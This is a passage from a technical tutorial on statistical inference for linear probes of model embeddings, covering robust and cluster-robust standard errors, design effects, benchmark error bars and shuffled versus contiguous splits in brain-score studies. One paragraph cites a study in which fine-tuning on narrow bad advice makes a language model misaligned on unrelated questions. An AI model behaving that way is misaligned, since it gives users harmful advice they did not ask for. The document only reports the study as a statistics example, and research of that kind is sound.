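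$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76 and a cosine of 0.45, and a gap of 2 gives 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line.

The follow-up covered three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. Weighting each dimension only by its own variance, which amounts to comparing standardised coefficients, reduced R² on the language benchmarks from 0.94 to 0.002, so the correlations between dimensions are essential.

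The straight line fails when the classes are very unequal in size or hard to separate. It also fits less well when the reference probe is a difference of class averages (R² = 0.79). Training the reference probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and a researcher who has those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The method is mainly useful for comparing probes. The result applies only to texts like those used to estimate $\Sigma$.

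In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) used the covariance-weighted cosine to check which parts of a probe are stable enough to interpret. Their probes detect AI-generated images from the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Across five random seeds, the directions of a single linear probe had a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.989. They also split the probe into eight linear projections whose weighted sum gives the score. The overall direction was still stable at 0.963, but the matched individual projections had an average absolute cosine of 0.289. An invertible matrix can mix the eight projections without changing the score if the final weights compensate, so the labels alone don't determine the individual axes.

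## Equal error variance: when the usual standard errors are wrong

The proof of unbiasedness wrote the estimation error as $\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$. If $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the errors given the embeddings, the covariance matrix of the estimates is

$$\mathrm{cov}(\hat\beta \mid X) = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \Omega X (X^\top X)^{-1}$$

This formula holds for any pattern of unequal variances and correlations. If the errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance, then $\Omega = \sigma^2 I$. The middle factor becomes $\sigma^2 X^\top X$, which cancels one of the inverses and leaves the textbook formula $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$.

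Now suppose the errors are uncorrelated but example $i$ has its own variance $\sigma_i^2$. Let $r_{ij}$ be the part of dimension $j$ that the other dimensions do not linearly predict for example $i$. The variance of a single coefficient is then

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{1}{\sum_i r_{ij}^2} \times \frac{\sum_i r_{ij}^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i r_{ij}^2}$$

The second factor is an average of the error variances, weighted by $r_{ij}^2$. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) calls an example's share of the total weight its partial leverage. The textbook formula uses roughly the unweighted average instead, so the usual standard error is too small if the error variance is larger where $r_{ij}$ is far from zero, too large if the variance is smaller there, and about right if the variance is unrelated to $r_{ij}^2$.

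When the error variance differs across examples, the coefficients are still unbiased, and with few dimensions and many examples they are also consistent and approximately normal. But the usual standard errors, t-tests and confidence intervals can all be wrong, and OLS no longer has the smallest variance among linear unbiased estimators.

### Why the errors of a probe have unequal variances

Economists call an OLS fit to a 0/1 label a linear probability model. A label that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. If the probability changes with the embedding, as it must for the probe to predict anything, the error variance almost always changes too.

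Suppose a probe predicts whether a text is toxic from one dimension, which equals 1 for 100 texts and 0 for the other 900. This dimension could be a sparse autoencoder feature that is either active or inactive.

| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 | 900 |
| Probability of toxicity | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Error variance | 0.25 | 0.0196 |

The slope is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.48. Linearity and zero conditional mean hold exactly, because a line can pass through any two averages. The correct variance of the estimated slope is $0.25/100 + 0.0196/900 = 0.0025$, which gives a standard error of 0.050. The usual formula applies the average error variance, 0.043, to both groups and gives $0.043 \times (1/100 + 1/900) = 0.00047$, or a standard error of 0.022. A nominal 95% interval based on this smaller standard error would contain the true slope only about 60% of the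 time.

If we swap the two probabilities, the two standard errors also swap, and the usual one is more than twice as large as it should be. The usual standard error is also too large when a dimension is symmetric around its mean, because $p(1-p)$ is then lower, on balance, at the extremes. For example, if a dimension is spread evenly over its range and the probability rises linearly from 0.1 to 0.9, the usual standard error is 13% too large. In a probe with thousands of dimensions that each contribute little to the prediction, the error variance may be almost unrelated to most of the $r_{ij}^2$. The usual standard errors are most likely to be misleading for the rare, skewed dimensions.

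Curvature has a similar effect. The best linear predictor of $y = x^2$ on the range 0 to 1 misses by 1/6 at either end and by 1/12 in the middle, so the squared error is four times as large at the ends as in the middle. You can't distinguish this from unequal noise by plotting the squared residuals.

Transforming the target can sometimes shrink the gap between the usual standard errors and robust ones, which allow for unequal variances. Ding regresses the foreign aid that countries receive on their population and other characteristics. The t-statistic for log population is −8.3 with the usual standard error and −4.5 with a robust one. With the log of aid as the target, they are −2.9 and −2.6, which suggests that a poor linear fit caused most of the gap. In data on Boston house prices, a large gap remains after the same transformation, so noise with unequal variance is the more likely cause.

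Texts also differ in how noisy their targets are. If the target is an average of human ratings, an average of two ratings has five times the error variance of an average of ten. If it is an average over tokens, short texts have noisier targets than long ones. In the birth-year probe, the embeddings of obscure people's names probably contain less information about the year than those of famous people's names, so the errors for obscure people vary more.

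### Robust standard errors and leverage

The robust, or sandwich, estimator replaces each unknown $\sigma_i^2$ in the general formula with the squared residual $\hat\varepsilon_i^2$:

$$\hat V_{\text{HC0}} = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i \hat\varepsilon_i^2\, x_i x_i^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

HC stands for "heteroskedasticity-consistent". A single squared residual is a poor estimate of the error variance for that example, but Ding shows that the average over all examples converges to the right value if the number of dimensions stays fixed. In the toxicity example, HC0 gives a standard error close to the correct 0.050.

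With many dimensions, HC0 is too small because residuals are smaller than errors. The reason is leverage, the weight that an example has in determining its own fitted value:

$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

The leverage $h_i$ is the amount by which the fitted value of example $i$ rises if we raise its target by 1 and refit. It lies between 0 and 1. The leverages are the diagonal entries of $X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, so their sum is the trace of that matrix. This equals the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X$, which is the $p \times p$ identity, so the leverages sum to $p$. The average leverage is therefore $p/n$, the dimension ratio with the intercept included. For the birth-year probe it is $4{,}097/8{,}000 = 0.512$, so raising a target by one year raises its own fitted value by about half a year on average.

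Three variants of HC0 enlarge the squared residuals to compensate:

| Variant | Replaces $\sigma_i^2$ with |
|---|---|
| HC0 | $\hat\varepsilon_i^2$ |
| HC1 | $\hat\varepsilon_i^2 \times n/(n-p)$ |
| HC2 | $\hat\varepsilon_i^2/(1-h_i)$ |
| HC3 | $\hat\varepsilon_i^2/(1-h_i)^2$ |

HC3 has a simple interpretation, because $\hat\varepsilon_i/(1-h_i)$ is the error in predicting example $i$ from a probe fitted to all the other examples.

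To see which variant is right, write $h_{ij} = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_j$. Each residual mixes the example's own error with everyone else's:

$$\hat\varepsilon_i = (1-h_i)\,\varepsilon_i - \sum_{j\neq i} h_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j, \qquad E[\hat\varepsilon_i^2] = (1-h_i)^2\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}^2\sigma_j^2$$

The matrix of the $h_{ij}$ is a projection, so multiplying it by itself leaves it unchanged. It follows that $\sum_j h_{ij}^2 = h_i$, and that the weights on the other examples sum to $h_i(1-h_i)$. If all error variances equal $\sigma^2$, the expected squared residual is

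$$(1-h_i)^2\sigma^2 + h_i(1-h_i)\sigma^2 = (1-h_i)\sigma^2$$

HC2 divides by this factor, so it is unbiased under equal variances. If the leverages are also equal, then on average HC0 gives the true variance multiplied by $1 - p/n$, and HC3 gives the true variance divided by $1 - p/n$. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Variance Estimation for Saturated Fixed-Effect Specifications*, derives these factors as large-sample limits.

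With 4,096 dimensions and 8,000 examples, HC0 gives 0.49 times the true variance and HC3 gives 2.05 times, so HC0 standard errors are 30% too small and HC3 standard errors are 43% too large. A nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis 17% of the time with HC0 and 0.5% with HC3.

Simulations in *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates* (Jochmans, 2018) show the same pattern. They fitted 250 control variables and one regressor of interest to 500 examples with equal error variances. HC0 was 47.5% too small and HC3 was 105% too large, and tests using them rejected 15.3% and 0.6% of the time, respectively. More data would shrink both errors. With 41,000 texts, the birth-year probe's dimension ratio would be 0.1, and both standard errors would be within about 5% of the true value if the error variances were equal.

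### Unequal variances with many dimensions

Robust standard errors are meant for unequal variances, and there HC2 also fails when dimensions are many. If every leverage is $h$, the HC2 estimate of $\sigma_i^2$ has expected value

$$(1-h)\,\sigma_i^2 + h\,\bar\sigma_i^2$$

where $\bar\sigma_i^2$ is an average of the other examples' error variances, weighted by $h_{ij}^2$. In the birth-year probe, 49% of the estimate would come from the example's own variance and 51% from those of other prompts. High variances come out too low and low ones too high.

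Suppose the error variance that matters for a coefficient, weighted by $r_{ij}^2$, is twice the plain average, and the $h_{ij}^2$ are unrelated to the variances. For the birth-year probe with equal leverages, the formulas give these multiples of the true variance, with the rejection rates of a nominal 5% test:

| Formula | Equal variances | Rejects | Unequal variances | Rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
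| Usual | 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 17% |
| HC0 | 0.49 | 17% | 0.36 | 24% |
| HC1 and HC2 | 1 | 5% | 0.74 | 9% |
| HC3 | 2.05 | 0.5% | 1.52 | 1.6% |

HC0 does worse here than the usual formula it was supposed to correct.

*Inference in Linear Regression Models with Many Covariates and Heteroskedasticity* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Newey, 2015) proves that HC0 to HC3 and a later variant, HC4, are all inconsistent in general when the number of covariates grows in proportion to the number of examples. The noise in the fitted coefficients then still affects the residuals, however much data is collected. HC3 standard errors can only be too large, so tests that use them are conservative. The usual formula remains consistent if the error variances are equal and it divides by $n-p$.

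A different function of leverage wouldn't solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *Robust Variance Estimation in Linear Regression*, points out that an example's leverage determines the total weight on other examples' variances, $h_i(1-h_i)$, but not which examples receive that weight or how noisy they are. The total is greatest at a leverage of one half, which is almost exactly the average leverage for the birth-year probe.

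Jochmans simulated 250 groups of three observations, with a separate intercept for each group, so the dimension ratio was about one third. HC2 was 20% too large when the error variance fell with the size of the regressor, and 14% too small when it rose. Dobriban and Su report better results for HC2 in *Robust Inference Under Heteroskedasticity via the Hadamard Estimator* (2018), with rejection rates of 4.5% and 5.9% at dimension ratios of 0.5 and 0.75. But they drew the regressors independently of the noise variances, so this was an easy test.

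Cattaneo and colleagues propose a correction that uses the equations for $E[\hat\varepsilon_i^2]$, which are $n$ linear equations in the $n$ unknown variances. Replacing the expectations with the squared residuals and solving gives unbiased estimates of the variances. Their proof of consistency requires every leverage to stay below one half, so the dimension ratio must also stay below one half. The birth-year probe narrowly fails this condition, and would need more than about 8,200 prompts to meet it even if all leverages were equal.

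Dobriban and Su show that the equations have a unique solution for almost every design matrix if $n \geq p + \tfrac12 + \sqrt{2p + \tfrac14}$, which means at least 4,189 examples for 4,097 columns. But they prove that the solution is numerically stable only when $p/n$ is below one half, and in their simulations the solution could be very unstable when $p$ was close to $n$. The estimated variance of a coefficient can also be negative. The method needs an $n \times n$ matrix, which is manageable for 8,000 prompts but not for a million tokens.

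Jochmans proposes a simpler estimate that needs only the leverages:

$$\hat\sigma_i^2 = y_i \times \frac{\hat\varepsilon_i}{1-h_i}$$

The second factor is the error in predicting example $i$ from a probe fitted without it. That probe is unbiased and independent of $\varepsilon_i$, so the product has expected value $\sigma_i^2$. The method works for any dimension ratio below 1, provided that no example has a leverage of 1. Its tests rejected 5.3% of the time at a ratio of 0.5 and 7.8% at 0.9, where two versions of the equation-solving correction rejected 12.9% and 20.9% of the time. Adding a constant to every target makes the estimates noisier, so birth years are better recorded as deviations from 1950 than as four-digit numbers.

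*Leave-out estimation of variance components* (Kline, Saggio and Sølvsten, 2018) uses a related method for quadratic functions of the coefficients, such as the variance of the part of the prediction that comes from a group of dimensions. Chen also uses products of different examples' residuals, which contain information that squared residuals lack. In an application to the promotions of colonial governors, this changed the significance of four of the five reported coefficients.

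The choice of formula can matter at much lower ratios. Cattaneo and colleagues regressed the wages of 436 men on an ability test score and 122 controls, a ratio of 0.28. The p-value for ability was 0.020 with HC0, 0.048 with HC2, 0.092 with HC3 and 0.058 with their correction.

These corrections have two limits that matter for probes. The theory of Cattaneo and colleagues, which Jochmans adapts, covers a few coefficients chosen in advance, with all other dimensions as controls, but not the whole coefficient vector at once. It also requires the relation to be so nearly linear that the mean squared nonlinearity is small compared with $1/n$. If curvature accounts for 1% of the variance of a target scaled to variance 1, the mean squared nonlinearity is 0.01, which is 80 times $1/n$ with 8,000 examples. Robust standard errors remain valid under curvature when there are few dimensions, which makes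 the assumption-lean reading of a coefficient workable, but these proofs don't support that reading when there are thousands.

### Testing for unequal variance

The Breusch–Pagan test regresses the squared residuals on the regressors. If the error variance is constant, $n$ times the R² of this regression approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per regressor. White's test adds the square of every regressor and the product of every pair to this regression, so it can also detect error variance that depends nonlinearly on the regressors.

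With 4,096 dimensions, White's test needs about 8.4 million regressors. Even with 125 dimensions, it would have about as many regressors as examples in a dataset of 8,000. The Breusch–Pagan test can be run with all 4,096 dimensions but is not very informative, since 4,096 regressors explain about half the variation in 8,000 squared residuals by chance. A more practical test regresses the squared residuals on the fitted value and its square, or on a few variables that might affect the noise, such as text length.

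Even then, the difference in variance is much smaller in the residuals than in the errors. If half the prompts have error variance 1 and half have 3, the birth-year probe's squared residuals, divided by $1-h_i$, would average about 1.5 and 2.5 in the two halves. Without that division, unequal leverages alone would make the residuals' variances unequal. Dobriban and Su note that White's original test compared the robust covariance matrix with the usual one. For the birth-year probe, this comparison would wrongly indicate unequal variances, because HC0 would be about half the usual estimate even if the variances were equal.

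A 0/1 label doesn't need a test for equal error variance, because its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the label is 1. For other targets, if a test has little power, its failure to detect unequal variances is weak evidence that they are equal.

### Weighted least squares

Robust standard errors leave the coefficients unchanged, whereas weighted least squares re-estimates them, giving noisy examples less influence by minimising $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2/\sigma_i^2$. If the weights are right, dividing each row of data by $\sigma_i$ gives a regression with equal error variances, so the Gauss–Markov theorem applies again.

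Weighting each text by the inverse of its error variance can make the coefficients much more precise. Suppose the target is an average over tokens and half the texts are ten times as long as the other half, so the long texts have error variance 1 and the short ones have 10. If length is unrelated to the embedding, the usual OLS standard errors are about right, but the variance of each coefficient is proportional to the average error variance, 5.5. With weights of 1 for the long texts and 0.1 for the short ones, it is proportional to $1/0.55 \approx 1.8$, about a third as much.

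Here the weights come from the known lengths of the texts. For a 0/1 label, they would have to be estimated as $1/\{\hat p(1-\hat p)\}$, where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability. The weight is 4 at $\hat p = 0.5$ and about 1,000 at $\hat p = 0.001$, so a few texts with predictions near 0 or 1 could dominate the probe. It is negative when the linear fit predicts a probability outside 0 to 1. Logistic regression keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but its coefficients measure changes in log-odds.

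If the relation is curved, weighting also changes what the coefficients estimate. OLS on $y = x^2$ over the range 0 to 1 has a population slope of 1. Weights that favour the lower half of the range pull the slope towards 0.5, the slope for that half alone. Weighting may therefore make a probe's coefficients more precise but have them describe a different mix of texts.

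## Uncorrelated errors: tokens, paraphrases and time series

Robust standard errors let each example's error have its own variance, but they assume that the errors of different examples are uncorrelated. Many probe datasets break this assumption because several examples come from one source. Tokens from one document share its topic and author. Paraphrases of one prompt share its difficulty, as do answers that a model generates from it. Statements built from one template, such as "The city of X is in Y", share its wording. Brain activity and other signals drift slowly, so each measurement resembles its neighbours. Any shared influence on the target that the embedding doesn't linearly predict becomes part of each example's error, so the errors are correlated.

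The coefficients are still unbiased if the errors average zero given all the embeddings, but the variance of a coefficient now includes covariances between errors. With $r_{ij}$ again standing for the part of dimension $j$ that the other dimensions do not linearly predict for example $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k r_{ij}\, r_{kj}\, \mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon_i, \varepsilon_k)}{\big(\sum_i r_{ij}^2\big)^2}$$

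The usual formula keeps only the terms with $i = k$. For two tokens from the same document, the product $r_{ij} r_{kj}$ and the covariance of the errors both tend to be positive, so omitting the terms with $i \neq k$ makes the standard error too small.

### The design effect

Suppose the examples come in groups of $m$, and any two errors in a group have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a simple average is then $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent errors, because each example has $m-1$ companions that partly repeat its information. This factor is the design effect. For a regression coefficient, the factor also depends on how strongly the dimension itself is correlated within groups:

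$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho$$

Here $\rho_x$ is the within-group correlation of $r_{ij}$. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

A researcher might fit a probe to 100,000 tokens from 500 documents of 200 tokens each. Errors in the same document might have a correlation of only 0.05 if the target varies from token to token, but 0.9 if the target is a label for the whole document, such as toxicity, that the researcher copies to every token.

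| Error correlation | Dimension's correlation | Design effect | True ÷ usual standard error | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 25,100 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 11.0 | 3.3 | 9,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 1,830 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 180 | 13.4 | 555 |

An error correlation of only 0.05 can double the standard error when each token shares a document with 199 others. A nominal 5% test that doesn't account for this would reject a true null hypothesis 33% of the time. In the last row, the 100,000 tokens provide little more information than one observation per document would. The factor by which the standard error grows differs between dimensions of the same probe, so no single correction works for all the coefficients.

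Unequal document lengths make the problem worse. If half the documents have 100 tokens and half have 300, the average length is still 200, but $m$ in the formula becomes 250, because it is an average over tokens and three quarters of the tokens are in the long documents.

Subtracting each document's averages from the target and the embeddings can reduce the problem. This removes whatever all the tokens of a document share, so the coefficients describe differences between tokens within a document. It doesn't remove the extra correlation between neighbouring tokens, and it can't be used when the target is a document label, because a label that is the same for every token in a document becomes zero everywhere.

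### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster is a set of examples whose errors may be correlated with each other but not with errors outside the set. The cluster-robust formula estimates the covariance matrix of the coefficients without assuming any particular correlation within clusters:

$$\hat V = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{g=1}^{G} u_g u_g^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}, \qquad u_g = \sum_{i \in g} x_i \hat\varepsilon_i$$

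For each of the $G$ clusters, we multiply every embedding by its residual and add the results into one vector. Positively correlated errors make these vectors longer and so raise the estimated variance. If every cluster contains one example, the formula reduces to HC0.

The cluster should be the largest unit within which errors may be related, which is usually the unit that the researcher sampled. For paraphrases it is the original prompt, and for tokens it is the document, or the author if the dataset has several documents by each. Clusters that are too small leave out real covariances, while using larger clusters than necessary still allows for every covariance but leaves fewer clusters. If a dataset combines every template with every city, two errors can be related through a shared template or a shared city. The researcher can then add the covariance matrix clustered by template to the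 one clustered by city and subtract the one clustered by template–city pair.

The number of clusters limits how many coefficients a researcher can test jointly. By the normal equations, the $G$ vectors $u_g$ sum to zero, so they span at most $G-1$ dimensions and $\hat V$ has rank at most $G-1$. With errors clustered by document and 500 documents, a joint test can cover at most 499 of 4,096 slopes, however many tokens the documents contain.

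The formula also needs many clusters to be accurate. With few, the estimate is noisy, and it tends to be too small because the fit absorbs part of each cluster's shared error. The usual precaution is to compare the t-statistic with a t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. For eight clusters, this raises the threshold of a 5% test from 1.96 to 2.36. This can still fail if one cluster is much larger than the rest or if a dimension varies in only a few of them. Fitting thousands of dimensions also shrinks the residuals, as with HC0. Refitting the probe while leaving out one cluster at a time gives a more cautious estimate, the counterpart of HC3.

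### Resampling and shuffling whole groups

The block bootstrap estimates standard errors by simulation instead of a formula. It draws whole clusters with replacement, refits the probe to each new dataset and uses the spread of each coefficient across the refits as its standard error. Drawing single tokens would wrongly treat them as independent, as the usual formula does. A long recording has no natural clusters, so the researcher cuts it into blocks of consecutive measurements, each longer than the autocorrelation lasts.

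A within-group permutation test shuffles the targets among the tokens of each document, refits the probe and repeats this many times. If the real fit is better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the embeddings are related to the target within documents. Differences between documents can't produce this result, because shuffling leaves each document's average target unchanged. The test applies to the embedding as a whole, because shuffling breaks the target's relation to every dimension at once. If the target is a document label, the researcher must shuffle labels between whole documents instead.

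Shuffling within a document also assumes that its tokens are interchangeable, which isn't true if neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than distant ones do. For brain recordings, Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, suggests methods that preserve the order of nearby measurements, such as shuffling whole blocks or rotating the recording by a random amount so that its end wraps around to the beginning.

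### Many answers from few prompts

A benchmark score is an average, which is a regression with only an intercept. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies clustered standard errors to benchmarks whose questions come in groups. The formula is the cluster-robust formula with a column of ones as the design matrix. An intercept is constant within clusters, so its variance is multiplied by the full design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

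Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM contains each mathematics question in ten languages. The last column is the within-cluster correlation that the design effect implies if all clusters have the average size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ usual standard error | Implied correlation |
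|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

Generating several answers to each question also creates clusters. The extra answers reduce the noise from the model's random sampling but not the noise from the choice of questions, which only more questions can reduce. In an example by Miller, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and even infinitely many answers per question would lower the variance of the average score by only two thirds.

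The number of answers can be hundreds of times the number of prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why fine-tuning a language model on narrow bad advice can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. In one set of measurements, a judge model scored 5,200 answers generated from 8 distinct prompts. Two other sets had 2,100 answers from 83 prompts and 670 from 52. Nadaf therefore treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. If the 650 answers to each of the 8 prompts were perfectly correlated, treating them as independent would make the standard error about 25 times too small, but the real factor is lower because answers to the same prompt differ.

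The choice of unit changed whether one result was significant at the 5% level. An intervention during fine-tuning lowered a measure of misalignment, with p = 0.033 when Nadaf treated every row as independent and p = 0.052 when the rows were averaged by prompt. The strength of the evidence hardly changed, so the example mainly shows that a small difference in p can reverse a verdict based on a 5% threshold. The estimated effect also changed, from −0.541 to −0.647, because averaging by prompt gives every prompt the same weight, whereas averaging by row gives more weight to prompts with more paraphrases.

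Large effects can remain significant after the correction, even with few clusters. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether politically loaded wording shifts the stance of ten language models on ten topics. All 40 comparisons were significant in tests that paired matching questions, and 38 remained significant after clustering by topic.

### Predicting brain recordings from GPT-2 XL

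The clearest case of dependence between observations distorting a conclusion about embeddings comes from neuroscience. Researchers there fit linear probes that predict a person's brain activity from a language model's embeddings of the text the person reads or hears. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, and they took this as evidence that the brain, like the model, works by predicting upcoming words.

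In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the three datasets from that study. They focused on one by Pereira and colleagues, in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner that took one scan per sentence. Its two experiments had 384 sentences in 96 passages and 243 sentences in 72 passages. They used ridge regression to predict the response at every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from each layer of GPT-2 XL, and measured the accuracy on held-out sentences.

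They compared two ways of choosing these sentences. Earlier studies of the dataset had used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually has neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Contiguous splits keep each passage entirely in one set. The early and late layers predicted best and the intermediate layers worst under shuffled splits, but this order reversed under contiguous splits. Across layers, the scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

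To find out what can produce high scores on shuffled splits, Feghhi and colleagues built features that encode only which sentences are close together in time, with no information about their words. Each sentence has its own column, smoothed only over neighbouring sentences in the same passage. If the first, third and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set, a regression on these features predicts the response to the second from the responses to the other three.

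Under shuffled splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL in both experiments and accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained. In a dataset by Blank and colleagues, which has a scan every two seconds while people listened to stories, the same features explained about 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. Under contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL did no better than chance on that dataset. The problem was milder in a third dataset, by Fedorenko and colleagues, which was recorded with electrodes on the brain's surface. The layer scores from the two kinds of split had a positive correlation of 0.62, possibly because such recordings are less autocorrelated than fMRI.

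Even when timing features score highly, some of the brain activity they predict may be a response to meaning, because sentences in the same passage are similar in meaning as well as close in time. With shuffled splits, a researcher can't separate the effects of meaning and timing.

*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), a larger re-analysis by the same group, tested 45 models and three ways of combining token embeddings into one vector per sentence. On the Pereira data, the correlations between layer scores under shuffled and contiguous splits were −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85. The correlations were again positive on the electrode data and mixed on the story data. Among models that use context, the claimed link between brain prediction and next-word prediction was significant in 6 of 12 analyses with shuffled splits, but it was not significant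 with contiguous splits for any dataset or method of combining tokens.

Hadidi and colleagues also tested OLS, which the 2021 study used. They chose the minimum-norm solution because GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions, far more than the number of sentences. Under shuffled splits, the timing features again did at least as well as GPT-2 XL. Under contiguous splits, the timing features necessarily scored zero because the columns for a new passage are all zero in the training set. GPT-2 XL's score fell but remained significantly higher than theirs. For the electrode data, that comparison had p = 0.031, or 1/32, the smallest value a one-sided signed-rank test can give with five participants.

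Keeping passages together when splitting the data does not remove confounding from omitted variables. Even with contiguous splits of the Pereira data, a sentence's position and length, together with word embeddings that ignore context, accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained.

In a review of an earlier version of this re-analysis, Nastase called its criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct" but warned against extending it to the whole field. The three datasets are small and unusual, and larger studies have found a link between next-word prediction and brain prediction. The published paper limits its conclusions accordingly. Of 28 studies on other datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed, only one used shuffled splits. But of the eight studies they found using shuffled splits overall, only one clearly said so, which makes the problem hard to spot.

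*LITcoder* (2025), which introduces a software library for such probes, reports the same inflation on two other fMRI datasets, Narratives and Little Prince. Scores were substantially higher with shuffled splits. Contiguous splits lowered them, and discarding the measurements at the boundaries lowered them further.

More recent work groups the data by default but has too few independent units of other kinds. Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, asked whether training on computer code makes a model's embeddings predict brain activity as well as training on English does. Because the question is about training, the independent unit is a trained model, not a sentence. Parra trained five copies of a small GPT-2 on English stories and twenty on four kinds of code, each from a different random start. On part of the Pereira data, the English models scored 0.053 higher than the code models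 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.060). They scored 0.057 higher than three untrained models, but this slightly larger difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, because three models give a poor estimate of how much untrained models vary.

### Holding out whole groups

Held-out accuracy measures performance on new examples only if the test examples are independent of the training examples, though researchers often treat it as a safeguard that needs no assumptions about errors. A random split of tokens puts parts of almost every document in both sets, so a probe can score well by using features that identify the document.

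Suppose a researcher labels each of 500 documents by coin flip and gives each document's label to all 200 of its tokens. With 4,096 dimensions and only 500 documents, a linear probe can still find a direction that separates the documents labelled 1 from those labelled 0. If every dimension has a within-document correlation of 0.3 and the dimensions are independent of each other, a probe trained on a random 80% of the tokens would classify more than 90% of the remaining tokens correctly. If the researcher held out whole documents instead, accuracy would be about 50%, because the labels are random.

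The group to hold out depends on the claim. To claim that a truth probe works on new statements, a researcher can hold out statements along with their paraphrases, but to claim that it works on statements of a new form, the researcher must hold out whole templates. If the researcher uses held-out scores to choose a ridge penalty or a layer, the splits used for those scores must also keep groups together. Otherwise, the choice favours probes that rely on document-specific features, and the researcher may interpret coefficients from the wrong layer, as the reversed ranking in the Pereira data illustrates.

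Time series need an unused gap between the training and test sets, because measurements close together in time can be correlated. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) recommends making the gaps longer than the autocorrelation of both the signal and the noise. It also recommends preprocessing the training and test sets separately, because some steps, such as filters that remove slow drifts, spread information across time points and can carry it across the gap.

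## Consistency and normality when dimensions are many

A 95% confidence interval is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Even with a correct standard error, this works only if the estimate is approximately normal and centred on the true coefficient. With a fixed number of dimensions, large samples guarantee both. If a probe has half as many coefficients as examples, that guarantee doesn't apply, and both properties have to be proved another way.

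### The argument for a fixed number of dimensions

Ding proves both properties by writing the estimation error as a product of two averages:

$$\hat\beta - \beta = B_n^{-1}\xi_n, \qquad B_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \xi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\varepsilon_i$$

Each entry of $\xi_n$ is an average of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, so by the law of large numbers it approaches zero. If $B_n$ also settles down to an invertible matrix $B$, the product approaches zero and $\hat\beta$ is consistent. By the central limit theorem, $\sqrt n\,\xi_n$ approaches a normal distribution with some covariance matrix $M$, so

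$$\sqrt n(\hat\beta-\beta) \to N(0,\; B^{-1}MB^{-1})$$

When the error variances are equal, $M = \sigma^2 B$ and the covariance matrix simplifies to $\sigma^2B^{-1}$. The proof also requires that extreme values be rare enough, which holds if the embeddings and errors stay within fixed bounds. But when a few activations reach the thousands, the normal approximation may be accurate only in very large samples.

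The argument holds the number of dimensions fixed when it assumes that $B_n$ converges to $B$. With 4,096 dimensions, $B_n$ has 17 million entries. Each is close to its limit, but the small errors add up. Suppose the dimensions are independent with variance 1, so that every eigenvalue of $B$ is 1. With 8,000 examples, by random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of $B_n$ lie between about 0.08 and 2.9. Inverting $B_n$ then magnifies the noise about twelvefold in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue. It would take 8 million examples to bring the eigenvalues between 0.96 and 1.05.

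### Letting dimensions grow with the examples

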